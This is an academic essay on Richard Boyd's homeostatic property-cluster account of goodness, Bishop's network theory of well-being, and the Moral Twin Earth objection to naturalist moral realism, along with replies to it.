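Craver was right that we cannot use mechanisms to decide which kinds to recognize without a purpose in mind. But Onishi and Serpico conclude, much as Boyd did, that people choose the purpose and the world limits which classifications serve it.

An example from the literature is the distinction between Echizen and Matsuba crabs, which Japanese diners know as different delicacies at very different prices. Both belong to one species, and the names depend on where the crabs were landed. Diners who say that the difference isn't real may still find it a good guide to flavour. They seem to mean that the category is useful for little besides buying and eating crab. Gold, by contrast, is a useful category for jewellers, chemists and electricians, who want quite different things from it, and a category's boundary depends less on any one purpose when it suits many unrelated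 ones.

Some of the remaining choices affect only the description, like the three ways of drawing gold and its temperature. The others are mostly choices about what we want to use a category for. Neurologists deciding which drug to prescribe can be wrong about whether to treat both forms of multiple sclerosis alike, and a trial could show their mistake. But if one neurologist is running that trial and another is raising money for everyone with multiple sclerosis, they can count the forms differently, as one disease or two, without either being mistaken.

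## Goodness and well-being as property clusters

Boyd worked out his account of kinds partly to defend moral realism, the view that some moral statements are true largely independently of what anyone thinks of them. A moral realist has to explain what sort of property goodness could be. Boyd proposes that goodness is a property cluster, as health is, and that people can learn about it from experience. He offers this as an example of how a realist might argue, though he suspects it is close to the truth. In *Anti-Consequentialism and the Transcendence of the Good*, Adams (2003) defends the rival view that goodness transcends the natural world, but calls Boyd's theory the most plausible and promising form of naturalist moral realism.

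### Needs, goods and what holds them together

Consequentialists judge actions by their consequences, and Boyd calls his version homeostatic consequentialism. It begins with human needs, some of which are physical or medical. Others are psychological or social, and probably include love and friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, intellectual and artistic life, and physical recreation. Whatever satisfies an important need is a human good. Boyd leaves the list open because he thinks what people need is a hard empirical question.

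He then claims that these goods cluster in a wide variety of circumstances, partly because, in moderation, they support one another. Someone who plays football with friends every week gets exercise, company and practice in cooperating, and the company makes it easier to keep up the exercise. Boyd also intends the cluster to be social, in that meeting one person's needs tends to help meet other people's. For example, a vaccinated child protects her classmates, and a mother who has learned to read can teach her son.

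Social and psychological mechanisms also hold the goods together. Boyd's tentative list includes attitudes of mutual respect, political democracy, egalitarian social relations, customs and rules of courtesy, and ready access to education and information. He says little about how they work, but the economist Amartya Sen's research on famine suggests how democracy might. Sen observed that major famines have not occurred in functioning democracies with a free press. He argued that political freedom helps prevent famine because governments try harder to feed people who can read about their failures and vote them out.

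Boyd defines moral goodness by the goods and the mechanisms together. Actions, policies and character traits are good to the extent that they tend to satisfy the needs or to develop and sustain the mechanisms. A free press can therefore be good even in a year with no famine to prevent, because it helps sustain the mechanisms.

This definition is more complicated than the definition of a disease because the properties in the cluster belong to different sorts of things. Being well fed is a property of a person, friendship is a relation between people, and democracy is a property of a whole society. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson pointed out to Boyd that his general account seemed to require all the properties in a cluster to belong to the same sort of thing. Boyd agreed, but thought species had the same complication. For instance, stripes belong to individual tigers, and patterns of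 interbreeding belong to populations.

People need some way to balance the many goods they pursue. Boyd compares moral practice to designing cars. Economy, performance, handling, comfort and durability can conflict, but a designer who pursues each in moderation can achieve a good deal of all of them, and better engineering allows more of each. Similarly, a town that depends on a polluting factory might balance jobs against clean air this year while looking for a cleaner process. Boyd considers improving the mechanisms part of the good, and it also makes later conflicts milder.

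If Boyd is right, political history provides experiments for moral inquiry. Nobody could find out how much people need art until some societies gave at least some classes the leisure to make and enjoy it. Boyd also thinks that people understood how democracy supports other goods only after the first limited democracies existed, and that this experience enabled them to see what was morally peculiar about slavery.

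### Why moral theories agree about most actual cases

Philosophers often say that the main moral theories agree on nearly every actual case and differ mostly about invented ones. In one well-known story, a surgeon could save five patients by secretly killing a healthy visitor and sharing out the organs. In a real hospital, a surgeon who did this would probably be caught, and frightened people would stop going to hospitals. Protecting visitors and saving patients go together there, so someone who cares mainly about rights and someone who cares mainly about saving lives will both condemn the killing. They disagree about the story only because it assumes that nobody will ever find out.

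Boyd's theory explains this pattern. Moral theories give different weights to the components of the good, but the weights matter little as long as reliable mechanisms keep the components together. When a philosopher imagines a case without those mechanisms, the verdict depends on the weights. Boyd adds that many invented cases are indeterminate. The theories disagree about these cases because each gives a definite answer where none exists.

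An invented example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose that only freedom and security matter, that one theory counts freedom three times as heavily as security, and that a rival theory does the reverse. Suppose also that the differences between policies follow bell curves, with the same spread for both goods. If *r* is the correlation between differences in freedom and differences in security, the correlation between the two theories' scores is

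*ρ* = (6 + 10*r*) ÷ (10 + 6*r*),

and the probability that the theories agree about which of two policies is better is

½ + arcsin(*ρ*) ÷ π.

The theories agree about 90 per cent of the time when *r* is 0.8 and the two goods usually rise together, but only about 37 per cent of the time when *r* is −0.8 and one good usually falls as the other rises.

But if the two goods are unrelated (*r* = 0), the theories still agree about 70 per cent of the time, because both favour freedom and security. Agreement between moral theories is therefore weaker evidence of clustering than Boyd's argument suggests. Philosophers also tend to abandon theories that conflict with too many familiar judgements, so the theories that survive would agree about familiar cases even without clustering.

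Similarly, Boyd believes that people who agreed about all the non-moral facts, including facts about economics, human nature and the existence of gods, would agree about almost all the moral issues that arise in practice. This is hard to test because no two people have ever agreed about all the non-moral facts.

### Bishop's network theory of well-being

A person's well-being is how well their life is going. Boyd suggested in a note that well-being, too, was probably a property cluster. Bishop (2012) developed a theory of this sort in *The Network Theory of Well-Being*, and in the blog post *Feelin’ Groovy* he credits Boyd with sketching a very similar one in that note.

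Bishop's example is Felicity, who has a happy relationship, close friends, a sport she enjoys and a successful career. Her success at work raises her income, confidence and optimism. That optimism, along with her friends' support, helps her succeed at work. Bishop calls such a self-sustaining set of feelings, attitudes, traits, behaviour and successful dealings with the world a positive causal network, and he identifies well-being with having one. Bishop (2016) objects that theories which only list the ingredients of a happy life leave out its structure, and he compares this to treating an elephant as a random assortment of elephant parts.

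According to Bishop, a network is positive if it contains relatively many states that feel good, that tend to bring about good feelings, or that the person or the surrounding culture values. Scrooge, who sullenly and mechanically keeps getting richer, is in a cycle of success but does not have well-being.

A network is stronger if it could last longer and survive in a wider range of circumstances. Bishop compares a network to a running engine, which may be easy or hard to stall. More friends or greater happiness usually, but not always, make a network stronger. He cites evidence that optimistic older people are more likely than others to become depressed after stressful events, perhaps because they were unprepared for them.

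Many people have some good things in their lives without having a whole network. Bishop imagines removing the links from a woman's network one at a time. Eventually there is no fact about whether she still has a network, and after a few more removals she clearly has none. But a remaining friendship would still make her life better. Bishop therefore also counts fragments toward well-being, which are states that could be significant links in a network for that person. Having a friend is a fragment for most people, but Bishop thinks it would not be one for a misanthrope who could never thrive in a friendship.

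Bishop does not expect to defeat other theories of well-being by appealing to intuitions, because philosophers' intuitions differ. Some philosophers think a person whose pleasant experiences all come from a machine is as well off as someone who has the same experiences in real life, and others disagree. Bishop hopes to match his rivals on common sense and beat them at explaining positive psychology, the study of what goes right in people's lives. Researchers in this field study friendship, optimism, perseverance and much else, and have trouble saying what unites these topics. Bishop thinks they are all studying positive causal networks. However, the unity of a field is weak evidence for the unity of its subject, since researchers may group topics for practical reasons.

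### Evidence that good things reinforce one another

Bishop relies on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's hypothesis that positive emotions widen the range of thoughts and actions that occur to people, which helps them build skills, friendships and other lasting resources. If those resources later lead to more positive emotions, the cycle sustains itself.

In 2008 Fredrickson and colleagues reported a field experiment with 139 working adults. They randomly assigned about half to a course in loving-kindness meditation, in which people practise warm feelings towards themselves and others, and the rest to a waiting list. The meditators' positive emotions gradually increased. Those with larger increases tended to report greater gains in resources such as social support and a sense of purpose, and these gains were associated with greater satisfaction with life.

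Because the assignment was random, the experiment is good evidence that the course improved people's reported emotions. It is weaker evidence that the emotions produced the other gains, because the course might have produced both directly. The participants also rated themselves, and people who feel cheerful may rate everything in their lives more highly.

Laboratory experiments test single links in the network more directly. Bishop describes one in which researchers induced a good mood in some participants, who then gave higher ratings to candidates in a simulated job interview and were more likely to "hire" them. In other experiments, a good mood made people more willing to talk to strangers and disclose personal information. These results support the link from good moods to friendly behaviour, at least in the short term, but they do not show that friendly behaviour lastingly improves mood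 in turn.

Longitudinal studies cover more time but give less control over causes. Bishop cites a 1980 study by Paul Costa and Robert McCrae in which extraversion predicted people's positive emotion and life satisfaction ten years later. He also cites a 1998 meta-analysis of 137 personality traits. The average correlation between extraversion and well-being was only about 0.17, which would account for about 3 per cent of the variation in well-being between people. A later meta-analysis that separated different measures of personality and well-being found considerably stronger connections.

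Even a strong correlation over ten years would not show that sociability and happiness reinforce each other, because a lasting temperament may make some people both sociable and cheerful. This possibility is a greater problem for Bishop than for Boyd. On Boyd's definition, such a temperament could be the mechanism that holds a cluster together. Bishop officially adopts that definition, but he also describes well-being as a groove, or as success that breeds success, and these descriptions require the parts to affect one another.

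Bishop grants that someone could object to any link in his diagrams because the evidence shows only a correlation. A commenter on another of his blog posts, *A Fine Mess*, went further and observed that many psychologists measure what correlates with life satisfaction without assuming any feedback.

*The Good Life*, a review of Bishop's book of that name in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, raises the further empirical question of whether most lives have the self-sustaining structure that the best and worst lives may have. Someone may be doing well at work, for example, while things go badly at home. Bishop can describe such a life as a collection of fragments, but the more people's lives consist of unconnected fragments, the less reason there is to identify well-being with a network. The reviewer thinks that Bishop's evidence rules out extreme fragmentation. That seems fair, though much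 moderate fragmentation is compatible with everything above.

### Conflicts among goods

Boyd claims only that the mutual support among important goods tends to make conflicts between them milder. Some common conflicts are still not mild. A man who looks after his mother through years of dementia may lose sleep, friends and a career. Other goods are scarce by nature. When several people apply for one job, only one can get it, and that person's success does little for the others.

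Boyd's view fits the evidence better at the level of whole countries, where health, schooling, income and political freedom tend to go together. A property cluster allows for exceptions such as Cuba, which has combined long lives with one-party rule.

Goods can be strongly correlated across societies and still conflict in a particular choice, as Boyd's comparison with cars helps to show. Expensive cars are usually both faster and more comfortable than cheap ones, so speed and comfort are correlated across the market. But an engineer with a fixed budget has to give up some comfort to get more speed. People usually make moral choices with a fixed amount of time and money, so they can face hard trade-offs too. Boyd's theory may therefore be more useful to people designing institutions over decades than to a man deciding whether to move his mother into a nursing home.

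In the addendum to his essay, Boyd says he would be wrong if human nature allowed two or more stable ways of combining the goods, each of which neglected some of them to an unacceptable degree, and no future progress could overcome this. To invent an example, one society might provide close and dependable families but leave people little control over their lives, while another did the reverse. People raised in each society would come to feel most strongly the needs that their own society emphasized. Many moral disputes would then arise because the two sides were unknowingly relying on different moralities.

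Boyd accepts that this discovery would refute moral realism as philosophers usually understand it. We would have to distinguish two senses of "good", although there would still be facts about which arrangements were good in each society's own sense. Boyd calls his position optimistic for this reason, and thinks that any plausible defence of moral realism that treats goodness as natural needs similar optimism. Nobody has shown that the pessimistic possibility is false. Freer societies have often kept many of the benefits of close families, but it is hard to say whether the remaining losses are temporary.

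### Harmful patterns that sustain themselves

Bad things also cluster. A depressed woman may stop seeing her friends, sleep badly and do less well at work, and each of these can make her more depressed. Slave societies lasted for centuries. Slave owners used their wealth to gain political power, used that power to pass laws against teaching slaves to read or helping them escape, and used the slaves' labour to get richer. Depression and slavery may both be good examples of property cluster kinds, because finding a few of their typical features lets us predict others.

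So being stable and self-sustaining does not make something good. Boyd's theory doesn't imply that it does, because he starts with things that satisfy human needs and then claims that they cluster. The clustering explains why goodness is a useful category and why one good is often evidence of others, but not why friendship, for example, is good. To explain that, Boyd relies on the claim that people need friendship.

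Bishop's theory faces the same issue when applied to a single life. He considers a man, Sam, who has all the feelings, traits and successes that make up a network, but only because a demon happens to send them one by one. The parts do not support one another, yet Sam seems to be doing very well. Bishop replies that Sam has many network fragments, which explain his high level of well-being. This saves the theory from the counterexample, but it also suggests that well-being depends mostly on the parts rather than on the links between them. Sam does lack security, since nothing will help him recover if the demon stops.

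Bishop makes security part of well-being itself, because he counts a network as stronger if it could survive more. Suppose two women spend the next forty years in equally happy marriages and equally good jobs. Neither loses her job, but one would have fallen apart if she had, and the other would have recovered. On Bishop's theory, the resilient woman had more well-being throughout. Many people would say that both lives went equally well but that one woman ran a greater risk.

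Another difficulty arises from letting a culture's values help determine which networks are positive. In a society that prizes obedience in wives, a wife's obedience could win approval, the approval could make her content, and her contentment could make it easier to obey. Bishop's definition seems to count this network as positive, and the network might be very robust. Boyd can object that the wife's need for control over her own life is unmet. But if upbringing can change how strongly people feel their needs, as he allows in his pessimistic scenario, she may hardly feel this need.

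In *Feelin' Groovy*, Bishop considers a woman whose life is full of things she values but who is sad, or wicked, or does not desire what she has. He thinks that if his theory is wrong about her, its success elsewhere can make up for this. That is reasonable for a few strange cases, but less so when the case is the kind of marriage that is ordinary in many societies.

Boyd held that people learn which needs matter from political experiments, but Lenman (2013), in *Science, Ethics and Observation*, doubts that such experiments can confirm a moral theory the way experiments confirm a scientific one. He imagines inviting Plato and Aristotle to tea. They would be impressed by aeroplanes and modern medicine even if they knew no modern science. If we told them that slavery was now illegal nearly everywhere and that democracy had spread, Aristotle might be unimpressed and Plato appalled. If people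 had instead come to approve more and more of slavery, they would have regarded its spread as moral progress.

Boyd has a partial reply. Aristotle could have observed that slaves ran away, feared their masters and were separated from their children, all of which bears on whether their needs were met. But an observer could accept this and still believe that slaves' needs count for less than their owners'. The way goods cluster does not settle whose needs count for more. In a slave society, meeting the owners' needs may well depend on not meeting the slaves'.

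### Can a fact about clustering give anyone a reason to act?

Judgement internalism is the view that anyone who makes a moral judgement is at least somewhat motivated to act on it. *Moral Naturalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006) explains that this is a problem for anyone who thinks moral judgements are beliefs about natural facts, since people can apparently hold such beliefs without caring. For example, a woman might know that giving to a certain charity would be good in Boyd's sense and not care at all. If internalism is true, she is not really judging that she ought to give.

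The dispute is partly about whether there could be an amoralist, someone who makes genuine moral judgements and is unmoved by them. Internalists reply that a supposed amoralist uses "wrong" as if in inverted commas, to mean roughly what other people call wrong. Opponents such as David Brink find amoralists perfectly intelligible. David Copp takes a middle position. He holds that saying something is wrong normally suggests, but does not strictly imply, that the speaker cares, so "It's wrong, but I couldn't care less" would be surprising but still make sense.

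Boyd sides with Brink and accepts that both non-human thinkers and human beings could understand the facts about goodness and be indifferent to them. But he thinks internalists are right that people who don't care about morality usually seem to be missing something in their understanding as well. He explains this by appeal to sympathy. When people imagine themselves in someone else's situation, they learn how well or badly off that person is, and they also tend to be pleased at the person's happiness and distressed at the person's suffering. Someone who is never moved by moral facts is therefore probably deficient in sympathy, which is one of the usual means of learning those facts. Boyd compares this deficiency to a defect of perception.

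Boyd also admits that some sociopaths and con artists may understand other people's feelings through a theory of psychology instead of sympathy. A con artist may need to know exactly how lonely a widow is, for example. In effect, Boyd treats moral knowledge and moral concern as a small cluster, with sympathy as its mechanism. This explains well why amoralists are rare. But sympathy is an uneven guide to goodness in Boyd's sense, since people tend to feel more for one child whose photograph they have seen than for thousands of children they have never seen.

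A critic can accept all this and still object that Boyd has explained only why most people *do* care about the good, not why anyone *should*. According to Lenman, Boyd replied in a 2003 paper that theories of the good have the same "hypothetical normative import" as theories of chemical kinds. A theory of the good tells people how to classify things *if* they want to achieve the aims of moral practice. They must separately satisfy themselves that they admire what "good" refers to. Lenman thinks this separate task is the distinctive business of moral philosophy, and that observation can inform but not complete it.

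*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) makes a related complaint about realism in general. It argues that it is easy to be a realist about value if value is just another high-level property, but that many realists wanted something more, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard called "to-be-doneness".

Whether Boyd needs to supply this depends on what reasons are. On one theory, defended by Mark Schroeder, a person has a reason to do something if doing it would satisfy one of their desires. Facts about human goods would then give reasons to the great majority of people, who want at least some others to do well. They would give none to a complete amoralist, unless the same actions would satisfy other desires the amoralist had. Philosophers who believe that moral facts give reasons to everyone, regardless of their desires, will find this inadequate.

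Bishop faces the same objection and is less patient with it. In the blog post *The Normative and the Descriptive*, he argues that a person's well-being is valuable for that person, that well-being consists of positive causal networks and their fragments, and that these are therefore valuable too. He declines to explain why they are valuable, because that would tie his theory to a controversial theory of value. He does think normal people will be motivated to pursue a life full of things they find pleasant and valuable. He finds it absurd to demand that a theory of well-being also motivate someone determined not to care, since nobody rejects the theory of evolution because some people are unmoved by it.

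Bishop's argument is valid, but someone who doubts that positive causal networks are what matters in life can use the same reasoning in reverse to conclude that they are not what well-being is. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that parents who find Aristotle's account of a good life compelling may wonder why they should want something else for their children just because it best explains the work of psychologists. The reviewer suggests Bishop could reply that people already care about these networks under the name "well-being". Psychological research can show that the networks exist and what sustains them, but more research of the same sort would not be enough to show whether they are what people have cared about all along.

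### Well-being, justice and cruelty

Some value concepts fit the cluster model much better than others, and well-being fits it well. Its typical parts go together to some extent, and researchers have plausible ideas about why. A person who learns that a friend has begun sleeping badly and avoiding company has grounds to expect other troubles. For many people, it would also be pointless to insist on a yes or no answer to whether they are doing well.

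Excellence fits Boyd's theory less well. Adams argues that excellent things are too diverse to have the causal unity the theory requires. An elegant proof, a fine violin sonata and an act of great courage may all be excellent, but finding one is no reason to expect the others nearby.

Justice fits the cluster account only in part. Boyd regards justice and obligation as derivative from the good but does not work out how. Just institutions may well form a cluster. Where judges are honest, newspapers can expose corrupt officials more safely, and the exposure helps to keep judges honest. But people also call single events unjust, such as the conviction of a woman for a crime she did not commit. Her conviction would be unjust even if it did no damage to the courts and harmed nobody else. Such convictions do tend to undermine the mechanisms that sustain human goods, as a consequentialist might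 reply, but this seems to be the wrong explanation of her complaint, which is about what the court did to her.

Justice also concerns who gets what. Two societies could satisfy the same number of needs and be equally stable, while one met nearly all the needs of a favoured group and few of anyone else's. Boyd might answer that egalitarian relations are among the mechanisms that keep the goods together. But then equality is valuable because it has this effect, and whether it does is a question that research could settle either way.

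Cruelty fits the model worst. To be cruel is, roughly, to willingly make others suffer, out of indifference or for enjoyment. Competent speakers know this without any research and without knowing what else usually accompanies cruelty. Cruelty often leads to fear, resentment and revenge, but if a torturer's victim recovered completely and bore no grudge, the torture would still have been cruel. Research can, however, show who is able to suffer. After a review in 2021 found strong evidence that crabs and lobsters are sentient, the United Kingdom included them in its animal welfare law. A cook who reads the review may decide that boiling lobsters alive is cruel without changing her mind about what cruelty is.

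## How the word "good" gets its reference

Even if human goods cluster as Boyd believed, it does not follow that the word "good" refers to the cluster. A sociologist could accept everything Boyd claims about how friendship, health and democracy support one another, call the cluster "social flourishing", and still ask whether social flourishing is good.

In 1903, the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that for any natural property, such as producing pleasure, a competent speaker could sensibly ask whether something with that property was good. By contrast, nobody who understands the words needs to ask whether an unmarried man is a bachelor. Moore concluded that goodness was not a natural property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a now standard reply, that two expressions can pick out the same property without having the same meaning, as "water" and "H2O" do. Goodness could therefore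 be a property cluster even though no dictionary would define it that way. Something other than the definition in speakers' heads would then have to connect the word "good" to the cluster.

### Boyd's theory of reference

According to Boyd, a term *t* refers to a kind *k*, roughly, if and only if there are causal mechanisms that tend, over time, to make what people say with *t* approximately true of *k*. Typically, people have ways of recognizing members of the kind, at least in easy cases. They also teach one another roughly true beliefs about it and defer to those who know more. When a kind or property influences the use of a term in this way, Boyd describes it as causally regulating that use.

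The word "measles" fits this description well. Parents learn to recognize the rash, and doctors correct them when it is actually rubella, which looks similar. Medical schools pass on what doctors have learned, and researchers develop tests that catch doctors' mistakes. Each of these practices makes what people say about measles truer of one disease.

The theory allows a word to refer even when the people using it hold seriously mistaken beliefs. Boyd points out that Newton's followers were talking about mass and energy, although they were badly wrong about space and time. Biologists before Darwin were likewise talking about species, although they believed that God had designed each one.

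For "good" to refer to the cluster of human goods, the cluster must have had this sort of influence on what people call good. Boyd thinks it has. Given how people evolved, it is hardly an accident that they can recognize many of their own needs and other people's. Chemistry depended much more on luck, in Boyd's view, because seventeenth-century chemists had no reliable method for arriving at their guess that matter consists of tiny particles. Boyd adds that ideas about the good have changed as people learned more about human needs. He also observes that we try to identify the moral words of an unfamiliar language by looking for the words people use when they discuss human goods and harms.

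The last observation supports Boyd less than it seems to. A translator would also look for the words people use to praise, blame and decide what to do. In real languages, these are mostly the same words people use to discuss goods and harms, so the translator rarely has to choose between the two tests.

### The divine right of kings

Boyd considers an objection that philosophers often attribute to Marx. In the sixteenth century, many people accepted that kings had a divine right to rule. The interests of kings and aristocrats shaped this belief, and everyone else's needs had little to do with it. So something other than human well-being seems to have regulated moral language.

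Boyd accepts this account of where the doctrine came from. But he argues that telling peasants about the king's right could serve the kings only because talk of rights was, in other contexts, connected with the needs of ordinary people. He compares the doctrine to racist writing about intelligence. Class interests have distorted much of this literature, but the word "intelligence" in it still refers to intelligence, because real features of human psychology regulate the word's use elsewhere. This also makes the distortion effective, since readers believe they are reading about a trait they already know.

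This partly answers the objection, because a few corrupt uses of a word need not change what it refers to. But the doctrine may have worked for another reason. A king needed his subjects to treat "He has a right to rule" as a reason to obey. They might have done so because of their upbringing or their fear of God, whatever they believed about anyone's needs. A word that reliably gets people to act is useful to a ruler no matter which property regulates it.

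### Moral Twin Earth

In 1991 the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons described an imaginary Moral Twin Earth, modelled on Putnam's Twin Earth, where "water" applies to XYZ. Its inhabitants use "good" and "right" as we do on Earth, to evaluate actions, people and institutions. They are normally inclined to do what they call good, and they give it special importance when they decide how to act. But a different property regulates their use of "good". Horgan and Timmons suggested that this might be due to temperament, since the Twins might feel guilt more readily than Earthlings do and sympathy less readily.

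Väyrynen, in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, makes the two properties definite. On Earth, we are to imagine, "good" follows whatever produces the most happiness overall. On Moral Twin Earth it follows whatever people could will as a universal law, which is the test that Immanuel Kant proposed. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If Boyd's theory is true, "good" refers to the natural property that causally regulates its use.
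2. Different properties could regulate "good" in two communities that use it to guide action in the same way.
3. In that case, by Boyd's theory, the word would refer to different properties in the two communities. An Earthling who called an action "good" and a Twin who called it "not good" could both be right.
4. Intuitively, however, the Earthling and the Twin would disagree, and at least one of them would be wrong.
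5. So Boyd's theory is false of "good".

Suppose an Earthling thinks it would be good to kill one innocent person to save many others, and a Twin thinks it would not. If they had been arguing about whether XYZ was water, they could stop as soon as a chemist explained that the word applied to different liquids on the two planets. It is much harder to imagine them dropping the argument about the killing because a linguist had explained what regulated "good" on each planet. Horgan and Timmons conclude that the two communities differ in their moral beliefs and theories, but not in the meaning of their words.

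Bloomfield (2003), in *The Rules of "Goodness"*, thinks "good" was never likely to work like "water". Unlike water, for example, goodness comes in degrees and has an opposite. Bloomfield proposes a better model, "healthiness", which is also Boyd's favourite example of a cluster. Medicine for cats differs from medicine for people, so a vet and a doctor can give different advice without contradicting each other. Similarly, if some relevant difference between Earthlings and Twins explains their different moral judgements, both may be right. If there is no such difference, at least one side has made a mistake.

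This deals well with some cases. If breaking a promise leaves a Twin miserable with guilt for years, perhaps Twins really should be stricter about promises. But an Earthling and a Twin can also give opposite verdicts on the same killing, with the same victim and the same people saved, and differences in what is good for each species do not explain that disagreement.

### What follows for a cluster theory

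If premise 4 is right, a cluster can regulate the use of "good" without the word thereby referring to it. Boyd would then need another reason for saying that goodness *is* the cluster. Human goods might still cluster, the cluster might still be worth promoting, and goodness might even be the cluster.

One possibility is a theory of reference on which moral terms are what Väyrynen calls referentially stable, meaning that any two terms that play the same role, such as guiding deliberation in a certain way, are guaranteed to refer to the same thing. If "good" is referentially stable and refers to Boyd's cluster on Earth, it must also refer to that cluster on Moral Twin Earth, even though a different property has regulated the word there. The Twins would then be wrong about goodness when something has only one of the two properties. A cluster theorist would have to explain why the Twins are in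 error and not the Earthlings, which would be hard without a moral argument for valuing what is in the cluster. "Goodness is this cluster" would then be a moral claim that a Twin could understand and reject, rather than a finding like "water is H2O".

### Attempts to save the theory

Boyd's own reply draws on an idea of Hartry Field's. When Newton wrote about mass, he did not distinguish what physicists later called rest mass, which is the same for every observer, from relativistic mass, which increases with speed. Field argued that Newton's word partially denoted both. A statement of Newton's about mass is true if it is true of both quantities, false if it is false of both, and otherwise neither true nor false. Boyd thought "good" would likewise partially denote two clusters if human goods could form two different stable ones. According to Väyrynen, Boyd (2003) also says in *Finite beings,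 finite goods* that if the moral views of two communities developed towards incommensurable ways of flourishing, it might be appropriate to treat "good" as partially denoting both versions of the good.

Partial denotation makes sense for two traditions that have argued with each other for centuries, since both clusters may have influenced their shared vocabulary. It makes less sense for two planets that have never been in contact, because nothing seems to make the Earthlings' word partially denote a property that has regulated only the Twins'. Even if the word did partially denote that property, the claim that the killing was good would be neither true nor false. The Earthling and the Twin would be using "good" in the same sense, but both would be wrong to think their question had an answer.

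Copp (2000), in *Milk, honey, and the good life on moral Twin Earth*, argues that the thought experiment does not threaten naturalism, but admits that naturalists have difficulty accounting for the normativity of moral claims. A naturalist might, for instance, point out that good translations do not always preserve reference. If people on another planet fed their children a white liquid from animals unrelated to any on Earth, "milk" might be the best translation of their word for it. Likewise, "good" might be the best translation of the Twins' word even though the two words refer to different properties. This would explain why visitors from Earth would translate the word as "good", but not why they would keep arguing with the Twins after learning of the difference, when they would hardly keep arguing about milk. Horgan and Timmons (2000), in *Copping out on moral twin earth*, replied that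 Copp's efforts only made naturalists' difficulties more obvious.

Another approach is to give the two communities a common referent. *Reference Magnetism as a Solution to the Moral Twin Earth Problem* (Dunaway and McPherson 2016) argues that some properties attract reference more strongly than others, so speakers can refer to the same property even when they use their words differently. Earthlings and Twins could then disagree. But Boyd's cluster is unlikely to attract reference in this way, because it is a loose collection of needs and institutions with vague edges. A simpler property such as pleasure seems to have a better claim.

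Väyrynen's reply stays closest to what Boyd wrote. On Boyd's theory, "good" refers to a property only if a community's present use of the word matches that property and the community tends to learn more about it over time. Väyrynen asks what would happen if Earthlings and Twins continued to think about what is good, with no flukes or biases to mislead them. If their views converged, the same property was probably regulating both words from the start, and Boyd can accept that they were disagreeing about it. Boyd interprets past disputes over slavery in this way.

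Suppose instead that the two communities never came to agree. At most one would then be getting closer to the truth about moral goodness, and something must explain the other's failure. Perhaps "good" plays a different role in that community, or too many of its original beliefs were false, or its methods of reasoning are unreliable. Väyrynen argues that in each of these cases it is no longer intuitively clear that both communities are referring to the same thing, and the objection to Boyd depends on this being clear.

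Väyrynen has shown that how two communities talk at one time is not enough to refute Boyd. The second half of the argument is weaker. Each community could become steadily better informed about its own property, the Earthlings by learning what makes people happy and the Twins by learning which policies everybody could adopt. Väyrynen would say that the Twins were then reasoning reliably about something other than moral goodness. Yet both communities would still use "good" to decide whether to kill the innocent person. Anyone who thought they disagreed at the beginning could reasonably think they still do.

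### Whether the intuition is evidence

Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, doubts that intuitions about Moral Twin Earth tell us anything about what moral words mean. Putnam asked English speakers to apply their own word "water" to an unfamiliar liquid. Horgan and Timmons ask them whether a word in an imaginary foreign language means the same as one of theirs. Speaking English does not make someone an expert on that question.

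Dowell supports this with research on how children learn words. By the end of high school, the average child knows about 60,000 words, and has learned many of them from a single encounter. Blind children learn words as fast as sighted ones. A blind child may recognize water by its taste and feel, and expect to find it in bathtubs and sippy cups. These ways of recognizing water are good enough for talking to her parents, though they might not work on another planet. Children also learn moral words early, and it is implausible that they need a field linguist's skills to do so.

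Dowell recommends Ruth Millikan's theory of reference as an alternative. On this theory, roughly, a word refers to whatever it has had to correspond to for people to find it useful enough to keep using. Whether two words share a referent depends on their histories, which competent speakers may know nothing about. If the story stipulates that Earthlings and Twins have been tracking different properties, that stipulation rules out the shared meaning they would need in order to disagree, whatever readers feel about the case.

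This is a strong argument against trusting people's opinions about foreign words. But a similar problem arises without foreign words. In *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, Sinhababu (2018) imagines that you wake up in hospital after a spaceship crash, and nobody knows which planet you are from. You feel sure it would be wrong to push a man off a bridge to save several others. A forensics team then finds that your ship came from a planet where total happiness regulates moral concepts, and the nurse concludes that the crash has scrambled your moral judgement. Does the team's finding establish that it is right to push the man?

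The wreckage could help to show whether your word "water" refers to H2O or XYZ, but examining it seems a strange way to find out whether to push someone off a bridge. That is a judgement about what to do, which people can make without expertise in semantics. *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* similarly moves the problem from disagreements between communities to the thoughts of a single person.

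### Williamson and Clarke-Doane

Some philosophers accept that Earthlings and Twins do not disagree, a response that *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) examines. Williamson takes a similar line against Sharon Street in *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism* (2021). Street considers a view on which "good" refers to one natural property in our community and to another in a community with different attitudes. She objects that this is not really a realist view of value, because the two communities talk past each other and neither is making a mistake.

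Williamson replies that all this is equally true of "water" on the two Earths, yet nobody infers that chemical facts depend on our minds. Each community states a truth about a property that matters mainly to that community, and Williamson calls such properties parochial. When a leopard chases an impala, the leopard would judge a capture good and the impala would judge it bad. Both would be correct, and what nourishes or harms an animal does not depend on anyone's opinion. Two armies can likewise each call their own victory good without thinking that the enemy is mistaken.

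The leopard's judgement is easy to reconcile with the impala's because each concerns what is good *for* one animal, whereas the Earthling and the Twin are saying more than what would suit them. Williamson accepts that many philosophers would refuse to call a parochial word a moral one, but replies that much of our evaluation may still be parochial.

Williamson's essay collection *Good as usual* (2025) defends the broader view that values resemble other features of reality and that we can know about them in similar ways. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), presented at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association, Clarke-Doane grants that both communities may be stating mind-independent truths, but objects that this does not settle what to do.

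A visitor to Moral Twin Earth might know all the facts about both properties, including that she ought to kill one person to save five and that she ought-Twin not to ("ought-Twin" is the Twins' counterpart of "ought"). She cannot do both, and a perfect theory of what the English word "ought" refers to would not help her choose. Nor would it help to point out that she ought to do what she ought to do, since she also ought-Twin to do what she ought-Twin to do.

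Clarke-Doane thinks that one property being more natural than the other would not help either. He borrows an example from the philosopher Matti Eklund, in which two communities apply "tasty" to different foods. One community's favourite foods all contain a certain chemical element, so its word picks out the more natural property, but this would not show that its members had better taste.

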